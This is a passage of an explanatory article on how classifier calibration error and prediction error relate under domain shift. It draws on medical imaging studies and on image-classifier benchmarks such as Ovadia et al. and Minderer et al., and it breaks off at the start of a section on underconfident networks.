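# Calibration error and prediction error under domain shift

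## What do calibration error, prediction error and domain shift mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an X-ray or a sentence, one of a fixed set of labels. Most modern classifiers also give a probability for the label they choose, called the model's confidence. When a classifier is used on data unlike what it was trained on, it usually makes more mistakes, and its confidence often becomes a less reliable guide to how many. Whether these two problems occur together matters most to people who can't easily count the mistakes.

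Hospitals are often in that position. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to recognise a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (pleural effusion). They trained the networks on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, then tested them without further training on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For collapsed lung, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.836 with ResNet-50 and from 0.935 to 0.810 with DenseNet-121. For fluid, it fell by between 0.07 and 0.08 with both networks. The exact size of these drops is uncertain because the CheXpert test set had only 202 images. On the MIMIC-CXR images that the networks got wrong,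 their mean confidence was still between 0.70 and 0.83, where 0.5 is the lowest possible confidence in a yes-or-no answer. That alone does not prove that calibration had worsened, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence.

Zhang and colleagues could count the errors because MIMIC-CXR comes with labels. A hospital that has just installed such a model has no labels for its own patients. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes the usual way of monitoring radiology software as comparing its outputs afterwards with labels that radiologists must laboriously produce by hand. Until then, the hospital can judge the model only by its outputs.

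A hospital can use a model's confidence in its outputs in three ways. A clinician can read a single value as the probability, say 90%, that a diagnosis is right. The hospital can average the values over a month of patients to estimate the model's overall accuracy, a form of label-free accuracy estimation. Or it can rank the cases, let the model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold and send the rest to a radiologist, which is selective prediction. A model can be suitable for one of these uses but not another. For example, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li and Kamnitsas, 2026) names "overly optimistic" probabilities as an obstacle to estimating performance without labels, but a model may still rank its cases well even if every probability is too high.

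### Measuring the two errors

Prediction error is the share of inputs on which the model's answer is wrong, or one minus accuracy. Calibration is agreement between confidence and correctness. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one for which

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

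If a model is calibrated, eighty of every hundred answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. This definition covers only the top answer, the label the model chose, which can be too little. A review of calibration by appliedAI, a German AI organisation, gives the example of a car's camera system that labels an object "frog" with confidence 0.6. The driver would want to know whether the other 0.4 is on "cat" or on "human". A stricter definition therefore requires every probability in the output to be calibrated. Most of the experimental literature uses the top-answer definition.

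No finite test set contains enough answers at exactly 0.8137 to check the definition directly, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. For each bin they compute the mean confidence and the accuracy. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated model follows the diagonal and an overconfident one runs below it. The diagram leaves out how many predictions fall in each bin, so a dramatic departure from the diagonal may concern a handful of inputs. The expected calibration error, or ECE, corrects for this by weighting each bin by its size:

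$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, acc is the accuracy in that bin, and conf is the mean confidence in that bin. An example with 100 invented predictions and three bins shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Absolute difference | Weighted difference |
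|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| All | 100 | 0.84 | 76 | 0.76 | | ECE = 0.10 |

The prediction error is 24% and the ECE is 0.10. The last row also gives a cruder measure, the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy (0.84 − 0.76 = 0.08). A positive gap means the model is overconfident overall, and a negative gap means it is underconfident. The gap is smaller than the ECE here because the model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin, which partly offsets its overconfidence elsewhere. The ECE uses absolute values, so the bins don't offset each other. The ECE estimate also depends on the number of bins and the size of the test set, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

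### Calibrated is not the same as accurate

Suppose that 5 in 100 X-rays at a hospital show a collapsed lung, and that a program answers "no collapsed lung" to every image with confidence 0.95. It is right 95% of the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero, but it misses every collapsed lung. Both appliedAI and Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, point out that always predicting the base rate, the frequency of each label in the population, gives perfect calibration but no diagnostic information. appliedAI also describes the opposite case, a model that is always right but has low confidence. If it chooses among four labels with a confidence of 0.26 on every answer, its prediction error is zero and its ECE is 0.74.

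Real networks can also be more accurate but worse calibrated, though the contrast is less stark. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

They recommend temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The temperature is fitted on held-out labelled data. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the highest-scoring label stays the same, so the model's answers don't change. For the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and left the error rate unchanged.

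### What changes when the domain changes

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, with the set of possible labels unchanged. Data are in-domain if they come from the same source as the training set and out-of-domain otherwise. In medicine, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) traces such mismatches to a study's criteria for admitting patients and to differences in demographics and in how common a disease is. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) lists the three things that can change: the inputs, the frequencies of the labels, and the relation between inputs and labels.

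A change in the inputs alone is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the standard example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. What counts as a pedestrian stays the same, but contrast and brightness change. Such a change can be harmless. Badea and colleagues altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray networks in directions that do not affect the output, and a monitor of those representations still raised an alarm in all six trials.

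Label frequencies change when a disease is rarer or more common at the new site, while patients who have it look the same as before. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports 36 malignant cases among 78 in its test data from Duke, 27 among 103 at Emory, and 447 among 449 in a third collection, iCAD. A base-rate predictor built on the Duke figures would always answer "not malignant" with confidence 0.54. At Duke it would be perfectly calibrated and wrong on 46% of cases. At Emory, where malignancy is rarer, its prediction error would fall to 26%, but its calibration would worsen, leaving it underconfident by 0.20. On iCAD both would worsen, and it would be wrong on almost every case and overconfident by 0.53.

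In the third change, often called concept shift, the probability of a label given an input changes. Wald and colleagues mention the marks that technicians put on X-ray films. If one hospital marks the films of sicker patients, a model can learn to treat the mark as a sign of disease, which makes its predictions unreliable where technicians use marks differently. They also show how this shift affects confidence. Suppose a model assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to equal numbers of patients in two hospitals, and 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. In the pooled data, 90% are ill, so the model appears perfectly calibrated even though it is off by five percentage points in each hospital.

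Actual moves between hospitals tend to mix these changes. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, took a model that grades eye damage from diabetes and tested it on a second image collection. The share of patients in need of referral whom it caught fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. The images differed, but so did the protocols by which specialists had graded them, and the team concedes that its design cannot separate the two causes. (They attribute part of the loss to a "calibration shift", meaning decision thresholds in the wrong place. That is a different quantity from ECE.)

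The abbreviation OOD, for "out-of-distribution" or "out-of-domain", is used in different senses. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it to any difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. A large body of work on OOD detection is mainly about a narrower case, inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Any label it returns is wrong, so it should refuse to give one. Under domain shift, the correct label is still among the model's classes, and the model may well predict it. A detector that reliably catches inputs from outside those classes may be of little help with domain shift, such as X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*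 (2024) treats the two as separate axes, with a driving system's first encounter with a bicycle on one and familiar objects after dark on the other. The first axis is called "semantic shift", but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* also uses that term for changes in label frequencies and in the relation between inputs and labels.

### Four different correlations

The claim that calibration and accuracy get worse together under domain shift can refer to any of four comparisons, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

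When a single model moves from one test set to another, its ECE may or may not rise with its prediction error. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers on photographs with blur, pixelation and other damage at five levels of severity, and found that both errors generally grew with the damage. But prediction error can also rise alone. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy images, with confidence 0.95, and on 60% of hard ones, with confidence 0.60. If it moves from a hospital where 80% of images are easy to one where 20% are, its accuracy drops from 88% to 67% while its ECE stays at zero, so an operator can calculate the full drop in accuracy from the average confidence. Conversely, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, on software for grading prostate biopsies, warns that after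 a change of scanner or stain, confidence may stop matching the chance of being correct even where accuracy remains acceptable.

Someone choosing among models can also compare calibration error and prediction error across models on one out-of-domain test set. Minderer and colleagues report a strong correlation between higher accuracy and better calibration on several sets of unusual photographs. On ordinary in-domain photographs, they found something closer to the opposite within most model families, with larger models making fewer errors but having higher ECE. A correlation across models could hold even if each model had the same ECE on every dataset, so the operator of one model can't infer from it whether that model's ECE will change at a new hospital.

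To predict problems before deployment, developers need a link between in-domain calibration error and out-of-domain prediction error. Minderer and colleagues show that the models with the best calibration in-domain also tend to have the best calibration out-of-domain, but this finding doesn't cover prediction error. Temperature scaling can easily break the link because it can cut a model's in-domain ECE to almost nothing without changing any of its answers. The model will then make the same mistakes at a new hospital as it would have without scaling. Where the link does hold across a group of models, it may help a developer choose one, but it doesn't show which of that model's answers to doubt.

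That last task depends on confidence and correctness on individual inputs. *Tailored for Real-World*, a 2020 evaluation of a system that sorts pathology slides into four classes, found an accuracy of 78% over all slides from three test laboratories. Above three successively higher confidence thresholds, accuracy was 83%, 94% and 98%, though at the highest threshold the system answered for only 20% of slides. The developers had tuned the system's final stage on about 520 slides from each laboratory, so these domains were not wholly unfamiliar. A model with the same confidence of 0.95 on every input could not produce such a result. Yet when its accuracy is below 95%, each further percentage point of prediction error adds a point to its ECE, so its two errors rise and fall by the same amount across those test sets. Ranking quality, usually measured by AUROC (the AUC again, but with correct answers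 ranked against wrong ones), also doesn't depend on calibration, since halving every confidence value leaves it unchanged.

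## Why do miscalibration and error tend to rise together?

When a model moves from familiar to unfamiliar data, its ECE and prediction error usually both rise, largely because ECE compares confidence with accuracy. If accuracy falls and confidence stays the same, ECE has to change. Only experiments can show how far confidence falls in practice.

### From the confidence gap to the ECE

The confidence gap is easier to reason about than the ECE, and an inequality connects the two. Write $a$ for accuracy and $c$ for mean confidence over the whole test set. For each bin $m$, let $w_m$ be its share of the predictions and $d_m$ its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Then

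$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m w_m\,|d_m| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m w_m\,d_m\Bigr| = |c - a|.$$

The ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is the ECE with all predictions in a single bin. Merging bins can hide miscalibration but cannot create it, so, as Minderer and colleagues note, binning on its own always biases an ECE estimate downwards.

The ECE and the absolute gap are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, with prediction error $e = 1 - a$,

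$$\mathrm{ECE} = c - a = c + e - 1.$$

Since $c$ cannot exceed 1, the ECE of such a model cannot exceed its prediction error. A model that is wrong on 5% of inputs can be overconfident by at most 0.05, while one that is wrong on 40% can be overconfident by up to 0.40.

Now suppose the model moves to a new test set and remains overconfident in every bin. The change in ECE is the change in error plus the change in mean confidence. Dividing by the change in error gives the slope:

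$$\frac{\Delta\,\mathrm{ECE}}{\Delta e} = 1 - \frac{\text{fall in mean confidence}}{\text{fall in accuracy}}.$$

If confidence does not change, the slope is 1. If confidence falls as fast as accuracy, the slope is 0 and the ECE does not change. If confidence falls more slowly than accuracy, the slope is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90 and a mean confidence of 0.92 in-domain, and on new data its accuracy drops to 0.60 and its mean confidence to 0.80. Its error rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and its ECE from 0.02 to 0.20, so the slope of ECE against error is 0.18/0.30, or 0.6. An operator who watched only mean confidence would see a drop of 12 points, while accuracy dropped by 30.

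### When a model starts out underconfident

The same lag in confidence produces a different curve if the model starts out underconfident. The next example is also invented, and in each row all the bins are miscalibrated in the same direction.

| Test data | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Prediction error | Confidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
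| Mild shift | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Severe shift | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | +0.06 | 0.06 |

Confidence again falls more slowly than accuracy, by 9 points against 16 and then by 12 against 20, so the gap rises from −0.09 to +0.06. The ECE reflects only the size of the gap, not its sign, so it first falls and then rises. A researcher who tested this model only in-domain and under mild shift would conclude that calibration improves as error rises, while one who tested it only under mild and severe shift would conclude that calibration worsens.

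The dip in ECE need not reach zero, and it can disappear entirely if some bins are underconfident and others overconfident. If confidence falls at a steady rate between the last two rows, the gap between average confidence and accuracy closes at an accuracy of 0.65. At that point, half of the predictions might have a confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.60, and the other half a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE would then be 0.10, which is higher than it was in-domain.

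Some real networks are underconfident on in-domain data. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the cause is label smoothing, a training technique that replaces a target such as "certainly a cat" with "very probably a cat" and spreads the remaining probability over the other labels. They argue that label smoothing doesn't improve calibration in general and only changes the amount of shift at which the model is well calibrated. Temperature scaling on in-domain data removes the initial underconfidence, so the gap between confidence and accuracy starts near zero. If confidence then falls more slowly than accuracy under shift, it can only raise the ECE.

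### How much of the correlation is arithmetic?

Prediction error is $1 - a$, where $a$ is accuracy, and the ECE of a model that is overconfident in every bin is $c - a$, where $c$ is its mean confidence. Because both depend on accuracy in the same way, they will correlate even if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. If such a model were tested on many datasets, and its mean confidence varied independently of its accuracy with half the standard deviation, the correlation between its error and its ECE would be $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}$, or about 0.89.

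Calibration error and prediction error can also be highly correlated when confidence tracks accuracy almost perfectly. If confidence falls by 0.9 points for every point of accuracy lost, ten more points of error raise the ECE by only 0.01, yet the correlation is exactly 1. The slope of ECE against error is more informative than the correlation because it depends on how far confidence falls when accuracy falls, which is the empirical part of the claim that the two errors rise together.

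Estimating ECE also introduces an artefact. In a finite test set, the accuracy in each bin varies by chance around its true value, and because ECE uses absolute differences, this variation adds to the measured miscalibration. The variation is largest when accuracy is near 50%. In a bin of 100 predictions, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.017 if 95% of its answers were right and about 0.039 if 60% were. Its measured ECE would therefore rise with its error even though its calibration had not changed. When Minderer and colleagues compared networks from one family on ordinary photographs, whether the networks with more errors had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins. Large test sets and a moderate number of bins keep the artefact small.

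### Noise in the outputs

Minderer and colleagues also expect some correlation because random noise in a model's confidence scores would increase both errors. Suppose a calibrated model assigns an image a probability of 0.6 for label A and 0.4 for label B, so it answers A and is right on 60% of such images. Now let noise raise or lower the probability of A by 0.3, with equal chance. Half the time, the model answers A with confidence 0.9 and is right in 60% of cases. The other half, it answers B with confidence 0.7 and is right in 40%. Its accuracy has fallen from 60% to 50%. Its mean confidence has risen from 0.60 to 0.80, because the model always picks the label with the higher probability, and noise has often raised that probability. Its ECE has therefore gone from 0 to 0.30.

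If the model gives A a probability of 0.95 on an easy image, the same noise would never change the answer. It would still move the confidence above or below 0.95, so the ECE would rise without any new mistakes.

It is less clear that a new scanner or hospital affects a network the way random noise does, since it can shift every image in the same direction. Minderer and colleagues also found that the relationship between ECE and error differs consistently between model families, which the same amount of noise in every model would not explain.

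### Why confidence falls too slowly

A classifier computes its confidence from raw scores, one for each label. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. With two labels, only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a tie gives 0.5. The formula doesn't measure whether the input resembles the training data.

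Confidence therefore falls only if the shift narrows the lead. Blur may narrow it by removing details that separate the labels. A misleading feature may leave it unchanged, as the technicians' marks on X-ray films show. Suppose a mark adds 3 to a network's score for "ill", which gives a confidence of 0.95 on an otherwise uninformative film. At the training hospital, 95% of patients with such films are ill, so the confidence is correct. At a second hospital, technicians mark films regardless of illness, and half of the patients are ill. The mark still adds 3, so the confidence is still 0.95, but only half of those answers are right. For these films the slope is 1. A real shift probably weakens some features and leaves others strong but misleading, which would put the slope between 0 and 1. This account follows from how classifiers compute confidence, but it can't be used to predict the mix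 of weakened and misleading features in a particular dataset.

One might still hope that a network would become unsure on inputs that are very unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks does the reverse. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input. The proof multiplies an input by a larger and larger number $\alpha$:

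1. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
2. From then on, each label's score changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows.
3. The label whose score has the highest rate pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows without limit.
4. The softmax confidence in that label therefore approaches 1.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels have the same linear coefficients within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. Temperature scaling does not help, because the top score's lead still grows without limit after division by a fixed number. Radial basis function networks do not have this problem. Each training example contributes to the scores only in its own neighbourhood, so the scores and the probabilities become nearly equal far from all the examples.

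The more restrictive condition is that the input must be able to grow without bound. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested the construction on noise images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 8.1. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network's confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of them. But they had built those images to produce high confidence, and X-rays from another hospital lie much closer to the training data than those images do.

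Hein and colleagues' measurements on ordinary unfamiliar images are more relevant. Their CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test set, where its accuracy was 91%. On house numbers, photographs of classrooms and objects from other categories, its mean confidence was between 0.74 and 0.80. None of these images belonged to any of the network's ten categories, so accuracy fell by 91 points, to zero, while confidence fell by 15 to 21. This test is harsher than domain shift, but it shows confidence falling by only a fraction of what it should. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to have low confidence on noise and slightly altered noise. Its mean confidence on noise dropped from 0.83 to 0.10, the minimum for ten labels, but stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training set.

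### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists had argued about the same arithmetic in human judgement long before. In a typical experiment, people answer two-choice questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and state their confidence on a scale from 0.5 to 1. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on question sets where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Many researchers took this hard-easy effect as evidence of how people process information.

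Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, object that flaws in measurement produce much of the hard-easy effect. In their simplest example, four groups all have a true accuracy of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.75. By luck, two groups score 0.80 and look underconfident by 0.05, while the other two score 0.70 and look overconfident by 0.05. The result is a perfect hard-easy effect, although nobody is miscalibrated. This happens because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a chance error in accuracy also changes overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues add that careless reporting has a similar effect at the ends of the scale, because someone who ought to report 0.5 can err only upwards and someone who ought to report 1 can err only downwards.

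They estimated the size of both problems in 17 datasets from their own laboratory. Before correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 for each unit of accuracy, which is a slope of 0.63 against error. To remove the shared chance error, they measured accuracy on some questions and overconfidence on the rest. With that correction and another for the ends of the scale, the slope fell to 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They caution that each correction requires its own assumptions.

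Merkle shows in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that the effect appears exactly when the standard deviation of confidence, multiplied by its correlation with accuracy, is smaller than the standard deviation of accuracy. Almost any realistic judge meets this condition, even one who is perfectly calibrated on every question, because accuracy on a short test is partly luck. Merkle concludes that the effect cannot help psychologists choose between theories of confidence.

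Almost any classifier would likewise show a positive correlation between overconfidence and error, so the correlation alone cannot support a theory of how networks fail. The argument from chance applies only to small test sets. With an accuracy of 75% on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, far too little to account for a fall of 20 or 30 points. On 200 X-rays it is about 3 points, so it is worth measuring accuracy and overconfidence on separate halves of the data. The overconfidence still matters to a hospital, even though accuracy enters into both measures. If a model has a mean confidence of 0.80 and is right 60% of the time, its probabilities are 20 points too high on average.

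Another comparison by Juslin and colleagues is closer to domain shift. They compared 35 sets of questions drawn at random from a defined subject, such as all the countries of the world, with 95 sets chosen in other ways. In their view, quiz writers favour surprising facts, on which normally reliable clues lead to the wrong answer. Mean confidence was 0.73 on both kinds of set, but accuracy was 0.72 on the random sets and 0.64 on the others, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by as much as accuracy fell, a slope of 1. Different people took part in the different studies, so the comparison does not prove that the choice of questions caused the larger gap. But difficulty alone does not explain it, because among harder sets matched at an accuracy of 0.65, overconfidence averaged 0.05 on the random sets and 0.10 on the others.

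## What has been observed in image classifiers?

Photographs are convenient for studying domain shift because a researcher can degrade them gradually without changing what they show. A blurred photograph of a dog can keep the label "dog", for example, so the researcher can use the original labels to measure a classifier's accuracy and ECE at each level of degradation. The results show how far confidence falls when accuracy falls.

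### Calibration under growing damage

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of this kind. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested each network on its clean test set and on 80 distorted copies of that set, one for each combination of 16 kinds of distortion, such as Gaussian blur, and five levels of intensity.

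They also compared several ways of obtaining a confidence value. The simplest uses the softmax output unchanged, and another applies temperature scaling fitted on clean images. Dropout repeats each prediction many times, randomly switching off different units of the network each time, and averages the results. An ensemble averages the outputs of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points.

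Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage to the images increased, whichever method the team used. The table shows how the ECE varied across the 80 damaged test sets. Half of the sets had an ECE between the lower and upper quartiles.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
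|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped least where calibration was worst. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet it cut the lower quartile by 46%, the median by 29% and the upper quartile by 21%. A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the network's overconfidence on those images. Damaging the images makes the network more overconfident, by an amount that can't be determined from the clean images.

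The ensemble held up better, and its greater size doesn't seem to be the reason. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under moderate or heavy damage. More likely, separately trained networks make different predictions on unfamiliar images, so their averaged prediction is less confident.

A smaller experiment, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, showed that models can lose similar amounts of accuracy but very different amounts of calibration. As the digits were rotated further, all the methods lost accuracy at much the same rate, but their Brier scores diverged. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the labels. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it scores 0.14 when the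 first label is correct and 1.14 when the second is, so lower scores are better. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight in the network instead of a single value, had by far the best scores under heavy rotation. Its network was the least accurate on unrotated digits, but it was much less often confidently wrong on rotated ones. The method proved hard to use on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

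### 180 models on 79 datasets

Ovadia and colleagues varied the method of obtaining confidence and kept the architecture nearly fixed. Minderer and colleagues mostly varied the architecture instead. They collected 180 models from 16 families, each made up of models that share a design but differ in size or training. The oldest family, AlexNet, dates from 2012. BiT consists of large ResNets. The Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer don't use convolutions, the sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. CLIP learned from images paired with text and classifies ImageNet photographs by matching them to category names.

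One of the 79 test sets was ordinary ImageNet, and 75 were damaged copies of it, with 15 distortions at five severities. The other three contained new images:

- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs that its makers gathered by closely following the original procedure.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong.

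In every family, prediction error and ECE had a strong positive correlation, provided that the test sets covered a wide enough range of shift. For some families a simple power law described the relationship well:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = a \times (\text{prediction error})^k$$

Under this formula, doubling the prediction error multiplies the ECE by $2^k$, which is 2 if $k = 1$ and 4 if $k = 2$. Minderer and colleagues fitted $a$ and $k$ separately for each family. They take the pair to describe the family's calibration in general, which a single ECE on one dataset can't do. One of the best fits was for ResNeXt-WSL, a family trained on social media photographs and their hashtags. When $k$ is positive, the ECE given by the formula always rises with prediction error, so the formula can't describe a model whose ECE falls before it rises.

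Each data point in these correlations is one model tested on one dataset, so the correlations mix the effect of shift on a single model with differences between models on the same images. The results on damaged photographs are more useful to someone running a single model, because there calibration error and prediction error both generally grew with the severity of the damage.

Under domain shift, ECE rose more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families, with or without temperature scaling. In the three best families, ECE changed much less than prediction error, which means confidence fell nearly as fast as accuracy. Minderer and colleagues conclude that, for such models, losing accuracy probably matters more in practice than losing calibration.

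The effect of model size on calibration depended on how damaged the images were. On clean photographs, a large ViT was wrong 11.8% of the time and a smaller one 19.4%, but the large one had the higher ECE (0.017 against 0.010). In most families, the ordering by ECE reversed as the damage increased, and under heavy damage the larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated.

Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration in-domain usually did not carry over to shifted images, whereas Minderer and colleagues found that the model families with the best in-domain calibration largely kept their lead. The results may differ because Ovadia and colleagues compared methods of obtaining confidence. Some of those methods, such as temperature scaling, can improve calibration on clean images without changing how the network responds to unfamiliar ones, while a change of architecture, as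 between model families, can affect both.

### How the number of bins can reverse the result

On clean photographs, the ECEs of good models often differ by 0.01 or less, so flaws in the measurement can decide which model looks better. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models that differed in size, pretraining data and length of training. After temperature scaling, the relationship between ECE and prediction error across these models was close to linear, but whether ECE rose or fell with prediction error depended on the number of bins.

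Pooling predictions into a few large bins biases the ECE downwards, while chance variation in small bins biases it upwards. Minderer and colleagues worked out the size of this chance effect for a version of ECE that squares the difference in each bin. In a bin with $n_i$ images, the squared difference is too large on average by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\Bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C, A]\Bigr).$$

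Here $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. Confidence barely varies within a narrow bin, so $\mathrm{Var}[A]$ contributes most. If the accuracy in the bin is $p$, this variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%. The bias is therefore smaller for more accurate models. The covariance term reduces the bias further for these models, because their confidence tends to be more closely related to whether they are right.

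An invented example shows how the order of two models can flip. Model A is wrong on 20% of images and overconfident by 0.010, while Model B is wrong on 10% and overconfident by 0.016. To keep the calculation simple, each model's accuracy and overconfidence are the same in all its bins. The table gives the ECE a researcher should expect to measure on 40,000 images.

| Number of bins | Images per bin | Model A (20% error) | Model B (10% error) |
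|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.051 | 0.040 |

The less accurate model is better calibrated, and an estimate with 10 bins shows this. With 1,000 bins, chance variation alone makes that model look worse calibrated.

The artefact is too small to explain the calibration error measured under heavy damage. Minderer and colleagues generally used 100 bins, which put 400 images in each bin on most of their test sets. With bins of that size, a perfectly calibrated model with 50% accuracy in every bin would have a measured ECE of about 0.02. The plain CIFAR-10 network of Ovadia and colleagues had an ECE above 0.28 on a quarter of its damaged test sets.

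Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at ECE and prediction error together. They look for models that no other model beats on both, and found that changing the number of bins rarely changed which models qualified.

They also used the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, neither of which needs bins. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. Both scores penalise wrong answers as well as misleading confidence, so they correlate strongly with prediction error. To remove the influence of prediction error, the team fitted a straight line predicting score from prediction error and measured how far each model lay above or below it. The differences between families were largely the same as with ECE, and the largest ViT and MLP-Mixer models were still among the best.

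That result is good evidence that the families differ in more than accuracy and that binning did not create the differences. It can't confirm that calibration worsens as error rises, because subtracting the fitted line removes any linear relationship with error. The remaining differences don't reflect calibration alone, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates easy images from hard ones, which a model can do well or badly at any level of ECE.

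### Networks that start out underconfident

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found networks whose ECE fell as their prediction error rose. They tested three networks they call traditional (ResNet-50, ViT and the Swin Transformer) and three they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, published in 2022 and 2023). They used ImageNet, 95 corrupted copies of it (19 distortions at five severities), ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, and computed ECE with 15 bins.

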